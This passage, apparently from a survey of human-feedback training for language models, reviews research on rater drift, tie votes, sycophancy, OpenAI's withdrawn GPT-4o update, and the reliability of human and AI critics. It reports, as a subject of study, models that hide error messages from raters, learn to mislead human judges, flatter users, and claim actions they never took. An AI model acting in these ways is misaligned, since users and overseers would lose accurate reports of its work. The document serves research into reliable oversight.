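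A person's ratings can also drift over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores that 50 people gave while watching software agents learn three games. The same person often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to reach the goal. Their method turns the scores into comparisons within five-second windows and treats small differences as ties. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, the comparisons trained better agents than the raw scores did in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game.

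Converting the scores to comparisons removes the drift, but it also removes their absolute level. If an agent plays badly for a whole five seconds, the comparisons show only which moments were less bad.

Ji and Chen also found that, in the two harder games, a single reward function trained on everyone's pooled data did worse than separate reward functions that voted. They attribute this to conflicting labels. Voting reduces noise, but a 95-to-5 vote about the decongestant would still be wrong.

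### Letting raters reject both answers

Many of these problems come from forcing raters to pick a winner, which developers don't have to do. Chatbot Arena, for example, lets voters say that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters chose this option in 17.1% of 1.26 million votes cast in 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. A forced choice would have recorded a winner in each of these cases.

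However, voters became more likely to press the button for the same pair of models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even among votes from the same internet address. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, so the change did not show up in the rankings. Voters may have come to expect more, or they may have noticed more flaws, in which case the later votes are better at identifying failures. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but they could correct for most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models. This cut the average trend for individual models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

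Developers who discard "both are bad" votes along with ordinary ties lose the record of cases where both models failed. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of votes in three Arena datasets were draws, and that ignoring draws when updating models' ratings usually made the ratings better at predicting later votes. Draws were more common on very easy or factual questions, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) did find more ties between closely matched models, so it remains unsettled whether such models tie more often.

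*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses the rejections by treating "neither" as a third option with a score of zero, a fixed point that the Bradley-Terry model lacks. An answer's score is then the log-odds that a person would choose it over nothing, and a negative score means the answer is unacceptable.

Recording margins shows how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labelers reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Nobody paid, so the amounts may be unrealistic, but they can distinguish a spelling mistake from a dangerous dose. They can't reveal a warning missing from both answers, because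 they measure only the difference between the answers.

Margins also hide quality, since scores of 9 and 7 have the same margin as scores of 3 and 1. *AIR* (2025) found that training on high-scoring pairs produced much better models than training on low-scoring pairs with similar margins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only a slight effect, using 2,000 pairs of each kind. Whatever the effect on training, someone looking for failures needs to know which pairs scored low.

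Separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness do record this, and Elhassan and colleagues used them to find the failures on ECGs. But raters don't always keep the qualities apart. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* included outputs written for a different prompt, which should have lost marks for relevance but not for qualities such as fluency. The results implied that raters had difficulty separating such criteria from overall quality. A list of qualities can also omit the one that matters, and raters can give full marks to a falsehood they don't recognise.

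Chen and colleagues suggest asking for both a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether the answers are acceptable. The verdict would catch a dangerous answer even when both answers contain the same fault, but it would not make rare failures more common in the sample. If one answer in 100,000 fails, the 20,000 answers in 10,000 comparisons contain an average of 0.2 failures.

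## Failures that look like success to the person judging

Judging whether an answer is acceptable helps only if the rater can recognise an unacceptable one. Some bad answers will always get past raters by chance, but training on raters' judgements can make this happen more often, because the model learns to produce more of whatever they approve of, including failures they mistake for successes.

### What the rater sees and what happened

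Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this with a simple mathematical model of the rater. Every run of the system has a true return, the total reward it deserves given what the rater wants. The rater sees only observations of the run, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each run that could have produced them. She then judges the log by the average true return of those possible runs, weighted by her probabilities. This average is the run's apparent return.

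Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward function therefore gives each run its apparent return, give or take a constant, and training searches for the policy whose runs look best on average. The rater can be wrong about a run in two directions:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

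Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best possible one. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater and its average overestimation error is higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower, meaning it gave up something of value to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

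Their main theorem covers cases where training goes wrong, so that the policy it selects is not truly the best and the best policy is not one it would select. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy, on average,

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. So compared with the best policy, its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive, because both definitions concern only the rater's errors and the returns. The argument also applies to DPO.

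### An agent that hides an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, and the log will show either a success or an error. It can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. Or it can stop after installing the drivers.

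Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and hiding the failure costs a further *r*, because the rater would object to that if she knew. When the log mentions only the drivers, she can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If she gives a hidden failure the probability *p*, the log is worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*) to her. A failure she can see is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding failures therefore looks better than showing them whenever

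*p* < 5 / (5 + *r*)

With *r* = 1, the threshold is 83%. Even a rater who thinks it as likely as not that the agent hid a failure will reward it for doing so. If the installation succeeds half the time and *p* = 0.5, the average returns are:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
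| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time. Trying it openly then returns −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point. But if the rater is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure, she values that log at −4.4. The agent then learns to attempt the installation and show her the errors. This behavior, called overjustification, lowers the average return by 3.5 points.

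Developers who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this correction with a simulated rater in four cases where standard RLHF had failed. The correction found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of the three to luck. Real raters' beliefs are harder to specify and differ from person to person.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution, training the reward function only on what the raters saw. If the function is trained on the full run while the rater sees a clean log, it learns to reward discarding error messages. If it is trained on logs alone, it learns to penalize errors, and in theory it could later penalize an error that appears in a full run.

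Raters can also be uncertain about the future. Someone who rates a chatbot's hotel recommendation at the end of the conversation hasn't stayed at the hotel yet. *RLHS* (2025) argues that either kind of uncertainty can make RLHF go wrong, and proposes that people give feedback after seeing a simulation of what would happen next.

The problem has become more pressing now that models work for longer as agents and people judge them mainly by the final result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a second model to read the agent's whole record and point out any deception. A third model checks whether the record supports each accusation, and the agent loses reward if it does. The method works only if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistakes. On a role-playing task, it beat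 the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception, and it still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, however, and the method needs a complete record, which may not exist for a robot working in a kitchen, for example.

### A study of misled raters and the dispute over it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes real people worse at judging a model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct,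 and they could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and collected judgements of the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The raters didn't know which version they were judging, and they earned more money for correct judgements. For the stories, the researchers tried two learned reward functions, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

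| Task and reward | Rater error, before | Rater error, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Training barely improved the model's share of correct outputs, yet raters approved its outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

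Raters tried no less hard after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the rater's first test.

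Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary training, and many later papers cited it that way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. During reinforcement learning, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the average story has about 5,000. They estimate that this left 86–88% of examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward function didn't receive the story at all, so it could only score whether an argument sounded right. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code.

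Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on stories with the general reward, using a newer model, letting it reason before answering, and giving both the model and the reward function the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but may not be the only reason it learned to mislead.

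The original researchers replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward function to imitate raters without time to check long articles.

Nobody in this dispute has repeated the part with human raters, and the critics didn't retrain the programming model. The measurements of people's errors on these outputs still stand, but it is unclear how often normal training produces such outputs. A reward function without access to the story is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' rater, because the only improvement it can detect is a better-sounding argument. Developers can avoid this extreme, but raters' time will still be limited.

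*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

### Agreement where correction is due

Sometimes a rater prefers the wrong answer even when everything she needs to judge it is on the screen. Suppose a user writes that he is taking leftover antibiotics for a cold and is glad to be treating it properly. One reply congratulates him, which is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who should be corrected. The other explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. A rater may choose the sycophantic reply because it is kinder, or because she also believes that antibiotics cure colds.

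Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's learned reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The probability of endorsing the belief then changes by

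Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*), and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy grows exactly when the covariance is positive. If β is small, this means that endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time. If every endorsing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one, training raises this rate to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If endorsing answers score 1 point less, training with β = 1 lowers the rate from 30% to 14%.

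When training strongly favors high-scoring answers, a few high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 95% of endorsing answers score −1 and the other 5% score 5. The endorsing answers are worse on average, at −0.7, and weak training (β = 0.1) makes them slightly rarer. But strong training (β = 1) makes the few that score 5 much more common, which raises the endorsing share from 30% to 77%, an increase that a developer who checks only average rewards would miss.

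Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in average reward between endorsing and correcting answers has the same sign as the average log-odds, across the compared pairs, that raters prefer the endorsing answer. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. If raters prefer the endorsing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correcting answer 99 to 1 in the tenth, the correcting answers still have a slightly higher average reward.

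Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward functions. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Keeping the highest-scoring of several generated answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

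Researchers have derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. To apply this penalty, developers would need to detect such answers reliably, which is hard when the agreement is only implied.

### Whether raters prefer flattery

If raters generally preferred agreement, the preferred answers in existing datasets should be noticeably more agreeable than the rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) tested this in three datasets. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On test sets, its verdicts matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable,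 in percentage points.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Much of the preference also concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. These results are good evidence against the idea that human feedback teaches flattery because raters simply like it. But the overall figure hides the fact that Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A model might also learn from the valid claims that agreement is good in general.

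These results are compatible with the 30–40% that Shapira and colleagues found, because they looked only at prompts with a wrong belief and measured learned rewards instead of people's choices.

The difference between datasets may come from who rated the answers. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so a voter who describes a quarrel with her sister may be rating an answer that tells her she was wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the person who asked produce more sycophantic models than ratings by someone else. The figures for invalid moral claims fit this, with the paid workers behind HH-RLHF, who judged answers as if they had written the requests, falling between the other two groups. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models wrote the answers, so this does not test the conjecture.

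Sycophancy can also come from sources other than human ratings. In the Meta study, an AI judge scored answers on criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. A small model trained on those scores agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points when a profile of the user was placed just before the question, with no additional training.

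People who talk with a model seem to rate it lower for correcting them, but they don't always rate it higher for extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy questions with it or get its comments on their emails. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. The human participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions.

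When people can compare assistants directly, more of them choose the agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. If people had rated only the advice, they might therefore have favoured the sycophantic assistant less.

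### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it initially judged that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

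OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no general problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before its release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the new version anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

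The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward. If users like being agreed with, a model trained on their ratings becomes more agreeable and therefore does better in the trial. The expert testers could notice the problem because they compared the model with a written description of how it should behave. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with behaviour, even when trials with users look good.

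*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in thumbs-up data from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried some risk of disempowering them, for example if Claude took over decisions that they would be better off making themselves.

### When the rater's condition affects the rating

Someone who has spent six hours reading distressing conversations may judge a comforting answer differently from someone who has just arrived at work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for checking whether such differences distort the data. A rater state shift is a sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions and other pressures. It becomes a rater state confound when the recorded preference reflects that state instead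 of a stable judgement about the outputs. If shared conditions push many raters the same way, they produce correlated rater state bias.

Collecting more labels removes such effects only if they cancel out. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a warm answer and a blunter, more accurate one, while strained raters choose the warm one 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the warm answer wins 60% of comparisons, however many labels the developers collect.

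Correlation between raters also makes a dataset less informative than it looks. If there are 1,000 labels and any two have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as the average of ten independent labels. Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve this, because raters under the same strain may well agree.

So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions that would test it but haven't measured the effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who rank answers. Datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but usually not how long she had been working or what she had read before. Developers could get some evidence by showing raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift.

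Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose a bad label either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps and often praised details of the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so people had to remember the text to notice a swap. Even so, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a firm preference.

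Accuracy at predicting preferences, the usual check on a learned reward function, can also miss bad labels. When Wu reversed 10% of a dataset's labels at random, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Other feedback with the same weakness

Demonstrations pass on the demonstrator's false beliefs. They are safer in one respect: a person who writes an answer from scratch isn't judging the model's output, so training can't reward the model for impressing her. That protection disappears when the examples are answers that raters picked. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small language models on the HH-RLHF data, first by imitating the preferred answers and then with reinforcement learning or DPO. On average, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and the share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to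 over 80%. The imitation stage caused most of both changes.

If a method learns from corrections and treats an unedited draft as perfect, it rewards the model for fluent falsehoods, because they give the editor no reason to check them.

Interventions have the same problem when a method penalises the behaviour that led to a takeover. A robot can avoid the penalty by handling dishes more carefully or by chipping them on the side that faces away from the supervisor. Both reduce the penalty equally, so training won't favour careful handling unless another part of the reward depends on the state of the dishes.

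## Critiques find visible errors more reliably than omissions

A critique requires the rater to say what is wrong with an answer. A doctor who reads the two answers that recommend ibuprofen to a patient on blood thinners can write that both should have warned about bleeding. Unlike a ranking, her comment identifies where the answers go wrong and why. But neither answer mentions bleeding, so she has to think of the risk herself.

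### From noticing a flaw to training on it

A critique takes four steps to reach a model. The reader notices a flaw, locates it and describes it, and the developers turn that description into a training signal. Information can get lost at each step.

How a text sounds can affect whether readers notice its flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to read a model's reasoning about a moral question and say whether it contained a factual or logical error. Participants found fewer of the planted errors when the wording was confident. Those who agreed with the model's verdict also reported fewer errors, but this may be because finding an error led others to disagree.

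Readers who agree that something is wrong often disagree about where. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators checked 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Errors in the order of steps can also be harder to find than an error within one step. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) tested 23 AI models on finding the first error in reasoning about visual puzzles. On average, the models found an incorrect extrapolation 57.8% of the time, but steps in the wrong order only 28.7% of the time.

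A reviewer's description of a flaw can fail to show why they objected. Yeadon and colleagues also asked their annotators what type of error each solution contained, but three-quarters of the answers fell into two categories, so they dropped the question. Free comments can be just as uninformative. A reviewer who writes "unconvincing" next to a paragraph may have spotted a serious flaw, but nobody else can tell what it was.

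The training method determines how much of the doctor's comment is preserved in the last step. If the developers turn the comment into a low score, the model might learn to warn about bleeding, but it might also learn to write longer answers or avoid naming medicines. If they label the faulty sentence, they record where the problem is but not why it is a problem. They can also have a model rewrite the answer to address the comment, then train on the new version. This can preserve both the location and the reason, if the model doing the rewriting understands the comment.

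### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/36 into 1/6. Final-answer supervision rewards a model whenever its answer is right, so it would reinforce the crossing out. In step-level supervision, people label each step and can mark the crossing out as wrong even when the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues showed that training with human step labels beat final-answer supervision on mathematical reasoning, as *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) recounts. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of such labels.

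Hidden errors still occur in much newer models. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error that checking only the answer would have missed. The exact number is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

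The researchers then asked eight models to find the errors, with and without the correct answer to each question. Giving the models the correct answers raised their balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. The share of flawed solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement when the answer was right.

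Two further tests show how much the models relied on the answer they were given. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged the solution 66 points less often than when they had the true answer. When given a false "correct" answer for a sound solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where there was no error, so a critique that points to a specific step can still be made up.

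Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct mathematical solutions and left the final answer unchanged. Three AI judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. A judge could reasonably forgive some of these changes as typing errors, since the later steps still used the right number. But in a study by Sun and colleagues, which Taşaltı and colleagues summarise, the reasoning itself was invalid, and leading AI judges still marked up to half of the solutions as flawless.

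Showing a judge every step doesn't guarantee that it checks the conclusion against them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) added a sentence to an AI agent's reply to a customer, saying that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. An AI judge reviewed all six of the agent's steps, found them correct and reported no fault, with a confidence of 0.92.

### Errors that are not in the text

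The false claim about the subscription was at least visible. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal documents drafted by AI. An error of commission, such as an invented court case, appears in the text, so a lawyer can find it by looking the case up. An error of omission is something missing, such as a binding precedent that the draft never mentions. Nothing in the draft points to it, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

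A checklist can reduce this work. For example, a hospital could require every answer about painkillers to cover interactions with other medicines. But a checklist helps only with omissions that somebody has thought of.

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. Their readers flagged 69.0% of explanations that contained a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step or premise. They also flagged 15.5% of explanations with no error, so some of the correct flags were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common type of error in unaltered reasoning from six models, so the errors readers are worst at finding may be the ones they meet most often.

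AI judges can show the same weakness. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a judge with 26 billion parameters flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained a fabricated fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones. The judge was asked whether the answer followed, so passing a solution was partly justified if it could work out the missing step. That justification doesn't apply to a case in *LogicGraph* (2026), where a model had to derive a conclusion from listed facts and rules but left out the rule that connected the facts to the conclusion. A formal checking program rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

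In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave credit even to some mathematical responses that stopped partway through the reasoning and never reached an answer.

Readers routinely fill gaps in what they read, and this may make experts worse at finding some omissions. A doctor who knows that a dose is safe only for people with healthy kidneys might read the answer as if it said so.

### Errors planted in medical papers

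In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. They sent all three, over the course of the study, to 607 peer reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which over 60% of them reported.

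Some of the reviewers received training between papers. The training helped them find more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new approaches to peer review.

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, treats the low counts as strong evidence that peer review is inadequate, but a reviewer can notice a flaw without reporting it. In Times Higher Education's *Peer review not yet sunk*, a scholar who had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ experiment of this kind recalls telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. The journal never asked him to. His review was enough to reject the paper but would have scored badly as a list of errors. For training a model, the list matters more than the verdict, because the flaws he left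 out go unlabelled.

Reviewers seem to do worse when the problem is missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency usually means the paper leaves out something readers need, such as how patients were assigned to treatments. The papers and reviewers differed from those in the BMJ study, so the gap between a fifth and 30% is only weak evidence that omissions are harder to find.

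A study's result also affects how hard reviewers look for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the science editors' association EASE, summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers each assessed one of two versions of a trial that differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found fewer errors when it did, much as raters let faults pass in outputs that look successful.

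### AI critics from 2022 to 2024

Because people miss so many flaws, researchers began training language models to help find them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and they found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

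The models also had trouble describing flaws they could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong with the bad ones. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew, which suggests that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not put into their critiques.

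Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

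Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. However, a person had already found an error in every piece of code, so the test doesn't show whether the model can find errors that people overlook.

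In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A convincing critique could also persuade a rater to mark down a good answer.

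CriticGPT did invent bugs, and much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques produced reviews with fewer invented bugs and about as many real ones. They were more likely to delete its comments than to add their own, so they mostly filtered out false alarms. They could do less about bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

### Planted errors in 2026

AI reviewers now read whole research papers, and researchers have tested them the way the BMJ tested people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so he made it harder, partly by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

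The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure and exclusion. No system pointed out that, without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. Seven is a small number, and a language model matched comments to errors, with only spot checks by a person. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if every system started from what was on the page.

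Visible errors can still be hard to find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on errors planted in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors overall, and 83.3% when the results from six models were pooled. It caught 85% of errors in the design or analysis of experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. A reader can see the sign but may have to rework the derivation to know that it's wrong. So how hard an error is to check may matter more than whether it's visible.

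### What human and AI reviewers each find

Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI reviews with the official human reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. On average, humans and AI systems both commented on about 7 paragraphs per paper, humans alone on another 9, and AI systems alone on another 15. Both groups thus commented on about 23% of the flagged paragraphs. Humans wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems concentrated on particular claims, experiments and formulas.

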